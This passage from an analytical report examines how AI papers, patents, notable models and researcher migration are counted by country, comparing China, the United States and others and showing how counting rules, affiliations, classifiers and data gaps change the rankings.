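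For the United States to draw level with China, its share of the unknown credits would have to exceed China's by 27 percentage points, for example if 40 per cent of them were American and 13 per cent Chinese. This seems unlikely, because the known credits are 12 per cent American and 29 per cent Chinese. India's lead over the United States would disappear if the American share of the unknown credits exceeded India's by only 0.7 points, so the 2024 figures give no good reason to rank either India or the United States above the other.

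Comparisons over time are even less reliable. The American share fell by 3 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, as the unknown share jumped. If the unknown share in 2023 was about 14 per cent, the missing records would account for the entire fall. Stanford HAI attributes the jump to changes in the catalogue's coverage, and the *OpenAlex Methodological note* attributes the 2024 drop in OpenAlex's data mostly to one-time adjustments and temporary breaks. The American share of citations fell only from 13.0 to 12.6 per cent, which also suggests that American researchers did not suddenly publish much less.

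This catalogue has long lacked institutions for many papers. The OECD's observatory has affiliations for only about 51 per cent of its AI papers across all years, and it cautions that its figures for international collaboration may therefore be too low.

### The hundred most-cited papers

China's lead is smaller when measured by citations. Chinese papers received 20.6 per cent of AI citations in 2024, about one percentage point more than Europe's 19.5 per cent. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited papers from each year, again with full counting.

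| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

This test is far more selective than some other citation-based tests. The OECD's observatory, for instance, puts a paper in its "high" category if it averages more than 0.946 citations a year, so a paper cited once every year qualifies.

The ten places in Stanford HAI's chart have a total of 155 credits for the 100 papers of 2024. Hong Kong is listed separately from China and has 15. Adding these to China's 41 would probably count some papers twice, because they have authors in both places. But if six or more of the Hong Kong papers have no mainland author, the combined total is at least 47 and the United States is no longer first. The order of the top two could therefore depend on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. The 2024 list may also change as newer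 papers collect citations.

The top-100 list also uses a different rule for organisations. According to the appendix of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the list's compilers checked the authors' organisations and assigned each to the country of its headquarters. This rarely matters for universities, but it can assign a paper from a company's foreign laboratory to a country where none of the authors worked.

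### ResNet: written in Beijing for an American company

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun released in December 2015, is one of the most-cited papers in science. It introduced ResNet, a neural network in which each group of layers learns a correction to add to its input. This made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. The four did the work at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, while Zhang and Ren were doctoral students at Chinese universities.

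ResNet is a Chinese paper if papers are assigned by the location of the laboratory, and an American one if they are assigned by the location of the company's headquarters. Fractional counting doesn't split the credit between the two countries, because all four authors give the same affiliation. The affiliation line reads "Microsoft Research" and names no city. A database that lists the Beijing laboratory as a separate institution can assign the paper to China, but one that matches the name to the parent company will assign it to the United States. The paper doesn't list the student authors' universities, which would have given China a credit under any rule.

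The authors soon left. He moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in California in 2016 and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024. Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a Beijing company that makes image-recognition software, and Zhang joined him there. Ren helped to found Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving technology. By the end of 2017, then, three of the four were working for Chinese companies and one for an American company. (Sun died in 2022.)

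The laboratory's location is the better guide to where the skill was, both in 2015 and for several years afterwards. The headquarters rule is better for identifying which company paid for the research and could choose its direction. Neither rule shows who could use the result, because the paper was public and engineers everywhere adopted the design.

A few papers like this could reverse the top-100 ranking for 2024. If three of the papers credited to the United States came entirely from American companies' laboratories in China, reassigning them would leave the United States with 43 papers and China with 44. Microsoft alone had five papers on that year's list, though some or all of them may have come from its laboratories elsewhere. Corrections could also move papers from China to the United States, because Chinese companies have run laboratories there and the headquarters rule credits their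 papers to China.

### Authors with two affiliations

Many researchers hold posts at two institutions, sometimes in different countries. OpenAlex records every country linked to an author, and Stanford HAI gives each country full credit for the paper. If a professor with posts in London and Riyadh writes a paper alone, it counts as one British paper and one Saudi paper. The Nature Index divides an author's share of the credit between the institutions, so each country would get half.

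Double affiliation also distorts collaboration figures. The OECD's observatory counts a single-author paper as "no collaboration" only if the author has one affiliation. The London professor, who has two, is therefore counted as collaborating internationally even when writing alone. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* warns that such measures may overstate collaboration in countries where double affiliation is common.

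A second affiliation often reflects real work, but some universities have paid researchers to list them. In *Saudi Universities Offer Cash in Exchange for Academic Prestige* (*Science*, 2011), the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee reported that King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah was offering highly cited researchers abroad part-time posts worth about $72,000 a year, on terms that included naming the university as an affiliation. These researchers came from many fields, so the case doesn't show how common the practice is in AI.

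The effect on a small country could be large. A country's researchers might write 1,000 AI papers a year without foreign co-authors. If its universities then sign up 40 researchers abroad, each of whom publishes ten papers a year with four colleagues who have no link to the country, full counting adds 400 papers, a rise of 40 per cent. Fractional counting adds 40 papers, or 4 per cent, if it gives each recruit a fifth of a paper and splits that share equally between two institutions. Recruiting in this way therefore inflates the fractional count much less.

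### Papers signed by a company or a model

The affiliation rule works only when a paper names an author who works somewhere, and some recent papers don't. OpenAI's 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck objected to singling out the people who had prompted the model and checked the proof, because he regarded the result as the whole company's achievement. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

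When a company is the only author, an indexer has little to go on except the location of its headquarters. OpenAI's paper would then count as American wherever the staff had worked on it. The indexer could instead treat the company's name as group authorship and list the paper's country as unknown. A paper signed by Claude is even harder to assign, since a model has no employer in the usual sense. An indexer who assigned it to Anthropic, and so to the United States, would be deciding who deserves the credit.

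Publishers' rules keep most such papers out of journals, though a company can still post one on its own website. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, requires every author to be an identifiable human. That would exclude a company as well as a model. According to The Next Web, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement by mathematicians, asks people in their field to refuse authorship to AI systems.

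If only humans can be authors, the count also misses AI's contributions to papers. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share was 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. If a mathematician in Paris gets the main step of a proof from Claude, thanks it in the acknowledgements and signs the paper alone, France gets the whole credit under either counting method. If she named Claude as a co-author and the indexer assigned it to Anthropic, the United States would get a whole credit under full counting and half a credit under fractional counting.

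## What patent and paper counts miss about frontier AI

China leads in both AI patents and AI papers, with about six times as many patents granted in 2024 as the United States. But according to Stanford HAI, American institutions produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions 30. Its list comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which picks models that advance the state of the art, are historically significant or are widely cited. The list is therefore only a rough guide to frontier capability, though a much closer one than a count of patents. China's patent lead is very unlikely to come from the rule used to assign patents to countries, so the mismatch must come from what patents and papers measure.

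### Labs that keep their methods secret

To get a patent, a company has to publish how its invention works. This is often worthwhile for the maker of a phone component, who can buy a competitor's phone and take it apart to check for copying. Copying is harder to detect when the invention is a method for training AI models. A rival could read about the method in the patent and use it inside its own data centre for years without the owner finding out, so labs have good reason to keep such methods secret.

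The table compares companies' AI patent applications in the United States in 2025 with their notable models that year. Most of the patent figures come from *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), an announcement by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS. Those for IBM and Nvidia come from its full report, *Inventing AI*. The model counts come from a Stanford HAI chart that names only twenty organisations, and any it omits had at most one model.

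| Company | US AI patent applications, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | at most 1 |
| Google | 671 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 585 | at most 1 |
| IBM | 460 | at most 1 |
| Nvidia | 401 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 11 |
| xAI | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4 |

Google is near the top of both columns, so patenting and frontier capability can go together, but the first column does not reliably predict the second. OpenAI and Anthropic produced 26 notable models between them. If both had been Canadian companies, the American model total would have been about 24, behind China's 30, while the American patent total would hardly have changed.

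Alibaba's figure is low partly because it covers only the United States, and the company patents far more in China. Limited coverage doesn't explain DeepSeek's figure, because IFI CLAIMS found that DeepSeek holds no patents on its technology anywhere.

Over a longer period the older companies are even further ahead. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) counts the AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023, of which IBM had 9,138, Tencent 4,580, Samsung 3,737, Google 3,331 and Microsoft 2,863. For OpenAI, WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* gives 35 filings worldwide in late 2025, while *OpenAI Patents*, a page by the patent-research vendor GreyB, gives 140 patents. GreyB may count every filing in a patent family separately, but even its figure is less than 2 per cent of IBM's.

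The few patents these labs hold show little about their skill. According to WIPO, OpenAI's patents are mostly for product features such as image generation and text editing, not the design of the underlying models. Anthropic owns about seventeen patent families but filed only about one of them itself, according to the patent firm PatentVest. It acquired nearly all the others, and IBM filed the oldest ones before Anthropic existed.

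The largest owners of generative AI patents in 2025 include organisations that few people would call frontier labs. SoftBank, a Japanese investment and telecoms group, ranks first in WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*. The Chinese insurer Ping An is third, and State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, is sixth. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not in the top ten.

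Paper counts have a similar problem. Companies working without universities made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6 per cent), and universities working alone made one. Yet company researchers working without universities wrote only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 of the top 100 of 2022. Companies have not stopped publishing, since Stanford HAI counts their joint papers with universities separately and Google took part in seven of the 2024 papers. Some of the fall may also reflect stronger competition from universities.

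Labs have also become more secretive about their models. In 2025 the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models did not release the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. A university group can therefore write a highly cited paper about a model that it could not have built.

### Payments and targets

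Secrecy lowers patent counts in the countries where frontier labs are based, and incentives to file can raise them elsewhere. Chinese local governments began subsidising patent fees around 1999, and some later paid bonuses for granted patents. Many universities and state-owned firms had patent targets. An applicant whose costs are covered, or who needs another patent for a promotion, has a reason to file even if the invention is worth little.

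In *Patent Statistics*, Dang and Motohashi (2015) matched Chinese patents to company accounts and estimated that the subsidies had raised the number of patents by more than 30 per cent. They also found that companies with more patents spent more on research and had better financial results, so the inflated counts still carried some information. Their data predate the AI boom and cover all technologies. If the same inflation applied to AI patents in 2024, removing it would lower China's total from 98,000 to about 75,000, still nearly five times the American total.

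In January 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by the end of June and to end payments for granted patents by 2025. Yet worldwide AI patent grants, most of them Chinese, were 83 per cent higher in 2025 than three years earlier, according to IFI CLAIMS. This suggests that application subsidies were not the main cause of the boom, but it is only a partial test because other rewards remained, including a lower tax rate for "high-tech" companies that own intellectual property.

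Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, estimated the value of a patent from how far its owner's share price rose or fell, beyond what the overall market's movement would predict, in a short period around the grant. Investors in both countries valued AI patents more highly than other patents, in every branch of AI examined. The researchers argue that this is hard to explain if companies file AI patents mainly to collect subsidies.

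This is good evidence that the AI patents of listed Chinese companies have some value. It doesn't show that they are worth as much as American ones, because each comparison is with other patents from the same country. A share price could also rise because a patent brings tax relief. The method leaves out unlisted organisations, including universities, because they have no share price. This omission matters because organisations in the education sector own 18 per cent of the AI patents that Santarlasci and colleagues counted. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief on the study, nonetheless extends the result to university patents.

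Fang and colleagues scored how often private Chinese firms cite patents from each type of owner, adjusting for how many patents that type has and scaling the scores to add up to 1. Other private firms scored 0.467, state-owned firms 0.321, and universities and research institutes 0.212. They add the last two to get 0.533 and conclude that private firms are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on one another's.

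If private Chinese firms had no preference among patents from private firms, state-owned firms and universities, each type would score 0.333, and the two state-sector types together would score 0.667. The actual scores mean that private firms cite a university patent about 45 per cent as often as a private one, and a state-owned firm's patent about 69 per cent as often. American companies cite patents from universities and institutes about 90 per cent as often as those from other companies. Private Chinese firms therefore use inventions from the state sector, but counting university patents seems to overstate their usefulness to industry.

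Sigmon and Jiang (2025), in *China and U.S. signal openness to AI patents in the AI race*, describe both governments as actively encouraging AI patent applications. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) reports that the number of generative AI patent families published doubled from about 18,900 in 2024 to 37,800 in 2025. This encouragement is too recent to explain much of that increase, but it could raise later totals in both countries without any change in what their labs can build.

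### Weighting patents by citations

One way to allow for worthless patents is to count how often later patents cite each one. The United States had only 12.1 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024, but it ranks first by citations, with 51.9 per cent of all citations to AI patents against 29.8 per cent for China.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the grants are from 2024 alone and the citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024. American patents made up a much larger share of the total in the earlier years, and those older patents have had longer to collect citations. Santarlasci and colleagues use data that cover 2010 to 2023 for both grants and citations. In those data, the United States has about 19 per cent of the patents with known owners and 47 per cent of the citations. That is roughly 14 citations per patent, compared with 3 for China.

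Patents also tend to cite others from the same country, and this home bias distorts citation counts. In the figures for 2010 to 2023, the bias works against the United States.

| Citing patents from | Citations to US AI patents | Citations to Chinese AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 759,316 | 26,331 |
| China | 137,950 | 590,617 |
| Japan, the EU and South Korea | 144,751 | 17,221 |
| Rest of the world | 105,954 | 17,033 |
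| Total | 1,147,971 | 651,202 |

About 91 per cent of the citations to Chinese patents come from China, while 66 per cent of those to American patents come from the United States. The American lead is less than two to one in the total. It rises to more than eight to one among patents from Japan, the European Union and South Korea, which have less reason to favour either side. (Stanford HAI's text has the flow between the two countries the wrong way round, with Chinese patents cited often in American filings and American patents rarely in Chinese ones.)

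Even citations from third countries are not neutral. Applicants in the United States must by law disclose earlier work they know is relevant, so patents there tend to list many references. A Japanese company that files there may add American patents to its list to meet this duty, and because its lawyers read English more easily than Chinese.

The gap is only partly due to newer patents having had less time to be cited. Santarlasci and colleagues accounted for age by estimating how likely a patent was to remain uncited as it grew older. About 15 per cent of American patents were still uncited after some ten years, compared with 37 per cent of Chinese and 40 per cent of South Korean ones.

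Citations may not measure a patent's value at all. Santarlasci and colleagues cite research by Higham and others (2021), who compared common signs of a good patent, including citations, stock-market reactions and whether the owner keeps paying the renewal fees. These indicators generally gave different results about which patents were good. The market evidence in favour of Chinese AI patents and the citation evidence against them can both be correct, because they measure different kinds of value.

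Weighting patents by citations puts the United States first, as does counting notable models. The agreement is partly luck, because the patent count largely misses OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that put the country first in notable models. They own almost no patents, while IBM, Microsoft and Google own many of the American ones.

### Deciding what counts as an AI patent

Patent offices have no single official category for AI, so researchers have to decide which patents to include. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort patents into AI and non-AI. They started with PatentSBERTa, a language model other researchers had trained on patent texts, and trained it further on patents labelled by hand for the US patent office. They used 80 per cent of the labelled patents for training and the rest for testing.

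Two figures describe its accuracy:

Precision = AI patents correctly flagged ÷ all patents flagged

Recall = AI patents correctly flagged ÷ all real AI patents

Precision was 97.0 per cent and recall 91.3 per cent, compared with 40.5 and 37.5 per cent for the US patent office's earlier model. At those rates, in a collection that contains 1,000 real AI patents, the newer model would find 913 of them and wrongly flag about 28 other patents, while the earlier model would find 375 and wrongly flag about 551.

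| | New classifier | Patent office's model |
|---|---|---|
| Real AI patents found | 913 | 375 |
| Other patents flagged by mistake | 28 | 551 |
| Total flagged | 941 | 926 |

The totals are almost equal because the older model's mistakes nearly cancel out. Its total for a country could look sensible even though most of the patents counted had nothing to do with AI. But any list of leading companies or measure of citations per patent based on it would be badly wrong.

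The 97 per cent figure is probably too high for the full collection. The researchers used separate classifiers for seven branches of AI, such as machine learning, vision and speech, and counted a patent as AI if any one of them flagged it. Each non-AI patent therefore had seven chances to be included by mistake. Judging by the test results, the vision classifier wrongly flagged about five of 203 non-AI patents, and the error rates for all seven classifiers add up to about 5 per cent. Applied to the 712,000 Chinese patents from 2023 that the classifiers did not flag, that rate would mean about 36,000 mistakes, compared with 183,302 patents that they did flag. This is a rough estimate based on a handful of errors, and the true number would be lower if the classifiers tend to wrongly flag the same patents. A similar error would affect the American total, so the comparison between the countries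 should still hold.

The researchers had no hand-labelled Chinese patents, so they tested the classifier indirectly. They checked whether the Chinese patents it flagged as AI cite American AI patents more than other Chinese patents do, and whether they use similar technical vocabulary. Both were true in every branch. This suggests that the classifier finds the right subject, but it doesn't measure the classifier's precision or recall for China.

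By this classifier's count, the Chinese patent office granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the American office 48,197. China's figure alone is larger than the 131,121 that Stanford HAI counts for the whole world in 2024. China's lead over the United States is also smaller, at less than four to one compared with about six to one in Stanford HAI's figures. The two sources differ in more than their definition of AI, but a gap of this size shows how much the count depends on the analyst's choices. The share of AI patents that concern generative AI also differs by source. It is 8.7 per cent in WIPO's data, as Foley & Lardner report, and 16 per cent in IFI CLAIMS data.

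Fang and colleagues found that AI made up 20.5 per cent of all patents granted in China in 2023 and 21.2 per cent of those granted in the United States. Because these shares are so similar, China's lead in AI patents (3.8 to 1) is almost the same as its lead in patents of every kind (3.9 to 1). This makes it hard to treat its lead in AI patents as evidence of special strength in AI.

The share of patents devoted to AI also depends on definitions. In Santarlasci and colleagues' data, AI accounts for about 9 per cent of American patents and less than 2 per cent of Chinese ones. One likely reason is that their Chinese total of 14.7 million includes utility models, which are patents that the Chinese office grants without a full examination. Fang and colleagues excluded utility models and counted 5.4 million Chinese patents.

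Trends can mislead as well. American patents in natural language processing, the branch of AI that includes large language models, peaked at 7,930 in 2020 and then declined moderately, while Chinese patents rose sharply. Someone who used these figures to follow the frontier would have concluded that the United States was slowing down, when American labs were turning language models into the most important technology in the field. Secrecy can't fully explain the decline, because American patenting fell overall in this period.

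### The delay before work becomes visible

Patent offices usually keep an application secret for about eighteen months. If a lab had applied to patent a training method in December 2024, when DeepSeek began to attract wide attention, the public might not have seen the application until mid-2026. The patent is often granted even later, and statisticians then need time to collect the records. The latest complete year in Stanford HAI's 2026 report is 2024, so its figures mostly describe inventions several years old.

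Weighting patents by citations adds to the delay, because most AI patents receive their first citation two or three years after publication. An analyst who waits for reliable citation data measures the field as it was several model generations ago.

The delay also affects the figures for individual labs. IFI CLAIMS published its 2025 totals in July 2026, when many applications from the second half of 2025 would still have been secret. The totals must therefore either be incomplete or count applications published during 2025, many of which the companies had filed earlier. OpenAI may well be filing more than the 27 applications in the table. GreyB counts 7 OpenAI filings in 2022, 26 in 2023 and 42 in 2024, so the number was growing quickly.

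Papers appear faster than patents because researchers can post them online as soon as they finish them. But labs may delay publication or not publish at all, and citations take time to build up. Any of these delays makes a country that is catching up quickly look weaker than it is.

### Comparing the rankings

If patents and papers indicated frontier capability, countries should rank in about the same order on all three. The patent figures below, from Santarlasci and colleagues, are totals for 2010 to 2023 by the owner's country. The other columns come from Stanford HAI, whose charts show only selected countries.

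| Country | AI patents, 2010–23 | Papers in top 100, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 220,463 | 41 | 30 |
| United States | 80,371 | 46 | 50 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | not shown | 5 |
| Japan | 36,436 | not shown | not shown |
| Germany | 6,971 | 8 | not shown |
| United Kingdom | 2,517 | 9 | 1 |
| France | 2,143 | not shown | 1 |
| Canada | 1,771 | 5 | 1 |
| India | 1,255 | 4 | not shown |

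Patent counts rank countries in roughly the same order as model counts, but they reverse China and the United States, the pair most readers care about. Those two and South Korea take the first three places on both measures. For the six countries with figures for both, the rank correlation is about 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The count of the 100 most-cited papers puts China and the United States in the same order as the model count, by a margin of five papers.

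The total number of papers is a worse guide to frontier AI. China ranks first on that measure too, and India is level with the United States or slightly ahead, although India doesn't appear in the chart of notable models. Japan and South Korea have almost the same number of patents, but only South Korea appears among the countries with notable models.

So few countries make notable models that none of this is strong evidence either way. The United States and China account for 80 of the 95 notable models, and adding a single country can change the correlation a good deal. Germany is fifth in patents but probably had no notable models in 2025, since Stanford HAI counts only two for all of Europe, and those are British and French. Including Germany with zero models lowers the correlation from 0.88 to 0.70.

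Large, rich countries also tend to have more of everything. A ranking by economic size would put the United States first and China second, the same order as for models, without using any information about AI. Comparing companies is a better test because there are more cases and they vary more, and among companies the link between patents and models is weak.

### What the counts are good for

A government might want to know about more than frontier capability. Most uses of AI don't need the strongest model, and patents are quite good at showing where companies are applying it. In the data of Santarlasci and colleagues, carmakers and their suppliers are 5 per cent of the manufacturers with AI patents but own 16 per cent of those manufacturers' patents, probably because of work on self-driving cars. More than a thousand organisations in health and social care and 135 in farming, fishing and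 forestry also have at least one AI patent, and a list of frontier models would leave out all of these organisations.

Patents can also show how widely a skill has spread within a country. Fang and colleagues took the ten places in each country with the most AI patents at the start of their data and measured what share of later patents came from the rest of the country. In China that share rose from about 13 to 26 per cent. In the United States it rose from 28 per cent in the early 1980s to nearly half by 2010 and then levelled off. A country with AI engineers in many cities may find it easier to adopt new systems, even if two or three companies build all the strongest ones.

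Papers are a useful record of research training. Academic researchers write roughly two-thirds of AI papers, and doctoral students do much of that work. Some of those students later join labs that publish nothing. A country that produces many good papers is therefore likely to have many people who could work at the frontier, if they stay and get enough compute.

Changes over time are more informative than a single year's total, provided that the rule and the definition stay the same. China's growing presence among the 100 most-cited papers can't be a product of patent subsidies, and it fits with the growing strength of Chinese models. VoxChina's *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, based on all applications for invention patents in China from 1985 to 2019, describes a similar shift, with knowledge from Chinese organisations becoming more important than knowledge from foreign organisations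 working in China. The fall in American language patents shows that a trend can mislead when the proxy is poor, but it would be odd to ignore several indicators that move in the same direction.

### The ASPI tracker

The Critical Technology Tracker, from the Australian think tank ASPI, is the best-known attempt to turn paper counts into a ranking of technological power. It ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10 per cent of papers in each technology over five years. When it launched in March 2023, it covered 44 technologies and put China first in 37 and the United States first in the other seven. An August 2024 update covered 64 technologies and put China first in 57. News reports often presented these results as showing that China led the world in the technologies themselves.

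Counting only the most-cited 10 per cent of papers is a sensible way to exclude worthless ones, but it doesn't account for secret research. The tracker also gives a citation from a close colleague the same weight as one from abroad, which favours any country with a large research community that mostly cites itself. CSET got the opposite result for machine learning, which showed that the ranking depends on choices few readers of the headlines would have noticed.

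ASPI replies that its tracker measures high-impact research, not present capability. It treats research as a sign of where a country may be strong in future, and accepts that turning research into products also takes manufacturing skill, investment and suitable policy. This is a fair description of what the data can support, but it also makes the tracker harder to prove wrong, since a country that leads in papers but not in products may not have had enough time.

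The tracker's rankings match industrial strength in some fields but not in others. China leads in electric batteries, and Chinese companies dominate the world market for them. China also had almost half of the high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines in the first edition, yet its new airliner, the C919, entered service that same year with engines from a French-American company. In AI, the first edition put China ahead in machine learning and the United States ahead in natural language processing. The second ranking better predicted who would build the strongest language models over the next few years, but a reader in 2023 would have needed to know which ranking to rely on.

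## Following inventors and researchers who move

A patent or paper shows where its inventors or authors were at the time. They may leave soon afterwards, as the researchers behind ResNet did, taking their skill with them. To know which country has the people to build the next strong system, an analyst must first decide which country each person belongs to, then track the people themselves.

### One researcher in five countries

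Grace Lim is a hypothetical AI researcher. She was born in Malaysia, became an Australian citizen and earned her first degree in Britain. She now lives in Malmö, Sweden, and commutes to Copenhagen, where she works for a Danish company.

| Fact about Lim | Country | Data that use this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Malaysia | many censuses |
| Citizenship | Australia | migration data from international patent applications |
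| First degree | Britain | studies of authors at AI conferences |
| Residence | Sweden | patent counts under the inventor rule |
| Employer | Denmark | paper counts by affiliation |

If an American group bought the Danish company, a count by ultimate parent would add a sixth country.

Lim's residence and employer are the best guides to who can use her skill today. Her citizenship, like that of Plover's researchers, matters mainly for visas and for any attempt to bring her home. Her education shows which country's universities trained her. Her country of birth is a poor guide to her work, but it is convenient for studies that follow people over many years because it never changes.

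The country of a person's first degree doesn't change either, and CVs usually list it but rarely mention citizenship. Many studies therefore use that country as a stand-in for origin. This would make Lim British, even if she arrived at eighteen on a student visa.

### Counting inventors by citizenship

Patent records usually omit inventors' citizenship, but for many years most applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) included it. The treaty lets a company start seeking protection in many countries with a single application. Only citizens or residents of a member state may apply, so the form asks applicants for their citizenship and residence. Inventors are often not the applicants, but American law used to require every inventor to be listed as an applicant, and most applications covered the United States.

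Ernest Miguelez and Carsten Fink used these forms to build a database of migrant inventors. It has 6.1 million entries from 1978 to 2012, with both citizenship and residence for 81 per cent of them. Each entry is one inventor on one application, so a person with ten applications counts ten times. The database gives two migration rates for each country:

Immigration rate = resident inventors who are foreign citizens ÷ all resident inventors

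Emigration rate = citizens living abroad ÷ (citizens living abroad + all resident inventors)

From 2001 to 2010, foreign citizens accounted for 194,609 of the 1,070,571 entries for United States residents, an immigration rate of 18.2 per cent. China had 53,610 entries for citizens abroad and 141,902 for residents, an emigration rate of 27.4 per cent. India's emigration rate was 51 per cent.

Inventors move abroad more than most people. In 2000, 8.6 per cent of them lived outside their country of citizenship, compared with 5.4 per cent of adults with higher education and 1.8 per cent of all adults. They also tend to go to the United States, where 83 per cent of Chinese inventors abroad and 89 per cent of Indian ones were in the following decade.

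The same entries can be assigned to countries by residence or by citizenship. The table does both for 2001 to 2010.

| Country | By residence | By citizenship | Change, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,070,571 | 887,093 | −17 |
| Germany | 457,477 | 464,294 | +1 |
| China | 141,902 | 191,261 | +35 |
| United Kingdom | 135,582 | 147,570 | +9 |
| Switzerland | 53,153 | 35,742 | −33 |
| India | 38,486 | 78,051 | +103 |

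Counting by citizenship instead of residence reduces the United States' lead over China from 7.5:1 to 4.6:1, though the United States still ranks first. India's total doubles. Germany's hardly changes, because its roughly 25,000 entries for foreigners in Germany nearly offset the 32,000 for Germans abroad.

National averages also hide large differences between companies. Between 2006 and 2010, foreign citizens made up 57 per cent of the inventor entries at Microsoft in the United States, 21 per cent at IBM and 0.2 per cent at Renault in France.

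Citizenship is an imperfect measure of migration. An engineer from Beijing who becomes an American citizen counts as a native in these data, so the foreign share looks too low wherever immigrants naturalise easily. The forms also don't show where anyone studied.

The larger problem is that the best record of inventors' citizenship weakened just as the current AI boom was beginning. Since 16 September 2012, American law has allowed companies to file patent applications without listing the inventors as applicants, and inventors who aren't applicants don't have to state their citizenship. Many companies switched quickly, because withdrawing or transferring an application requires every applicant's consent and is simpler with only one.

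### Guessing origin from a name

Inventors' names are still on every patent, so some researchers use them to guess where people come from. They start with a list of names whose origins are known, calculate how common each name is in each origin group, and assign every inventor to the most likely group. This method works for any year and any patent office, and it can identify immigrants who have naturalised.

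Identifying inventors' origins by name measures something closer to ancestry than to migration. A third-generation American with a Chinese surname counts as Chinese, while an Australian who moved to California last year may be counted as a native. In the PCT data, Canadian, British and Australian citizens accounted for 19 per cent of the entries for immigrant inventors in the United States, and a method that can't tell their names from American ones could miss most of them. It would identify a Canadian citizen called Li as an immigrant, but would probably credit her to China.

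Lim's surname is common among Koreans and among Chinese families in south-east Asia. A program would probably assign her to China or South Korea, but she has never lived in either.

### The fall in moves to the United States

Career profiles provide more recent data. The company Zeki identifies people who have produced AI research, data sets or models, and assigns each person to the country where their job was located that year. Using these data, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Net flow (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

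Both net-flow figures are rolling 12-month averages. The 2025 figures are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they must be average numbers of people per month. Multiplied by 12, they give the United States a net gain of about 3,900 people in the peak year and 312 in 2025. In 2025, India had a net loss of 203 people and Canada 85, while Britain had a net gain of 62. The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the same data, so the fall has so far affected the growth of this group much more than its size.

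The 89 per cent may reflect departures as well as arrivals, because Stanford HAI measures mobility by net flow, which also falls when more people leave. If the figure is a fall in net flow, it can't show how much of the change came from people who decided not to come.

The data also leave out talent in China, so they can't establish Stanford HAI's claim that the United States is home to more AI talent than any other country. China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, according to *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* in The Economist. That count, by the firm Digital Science, includes many beginners, as 47 per cent of the Chinese researchers are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. Without students, China would still be ahead only if its full total were at least a third larger than the West's.

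Leaving out China also affects the flows. The 2025 figures for the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart add up to a net gain of four people. A total this close to zero would result if the data counted only moves between those countries. In that case, the American figure would leave out researchers who moved between California and Beijing in either direction, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

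People often update their profiles months after changing jobs, especially if they have been laid off. Stanford HAI uses the 12-month average to reduce the resulting volatility, but the average still excludes moves that nobody has reported yet, so the latest figures are the least complete. If half of all recent arrivals and departures were missing, the true net flow would be 52 a month, still 84 per cent below the peak.

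A small imbalance between arrivals and departures that are recorded late could matter more. If the profiles show 500 people arriving each month and 474 leaving, the net inflow is 26, and another 26 arrivals who hadn't updated their profiles would double it. The net inflow has very probably fallen a lot, but the exact percentage is doubtful.

### Authors at a leading conference

Conference papers are one way to include China in the comparison. MacroPolo, a now-closed research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo (2019) distinguished between the researchers' origin, graduate training and current workplace. In its later tracker, "origin" meant the country of a person's first degree.

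The first edition of the tracker sampled 675 researchers from the 2019 conference, and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for 2022. The Economist then applied the method to 600 randomly chosen papers from December 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. The table combines the MacroPolo and Economist results with figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025).

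| Share of authors, % | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29 | 47 | 50 |
| First degree in the United States | 20 | – | 12 |
| Working in China | 11 | 28 | 37 |
| Working in the United States | 59 | 42 | 32 |

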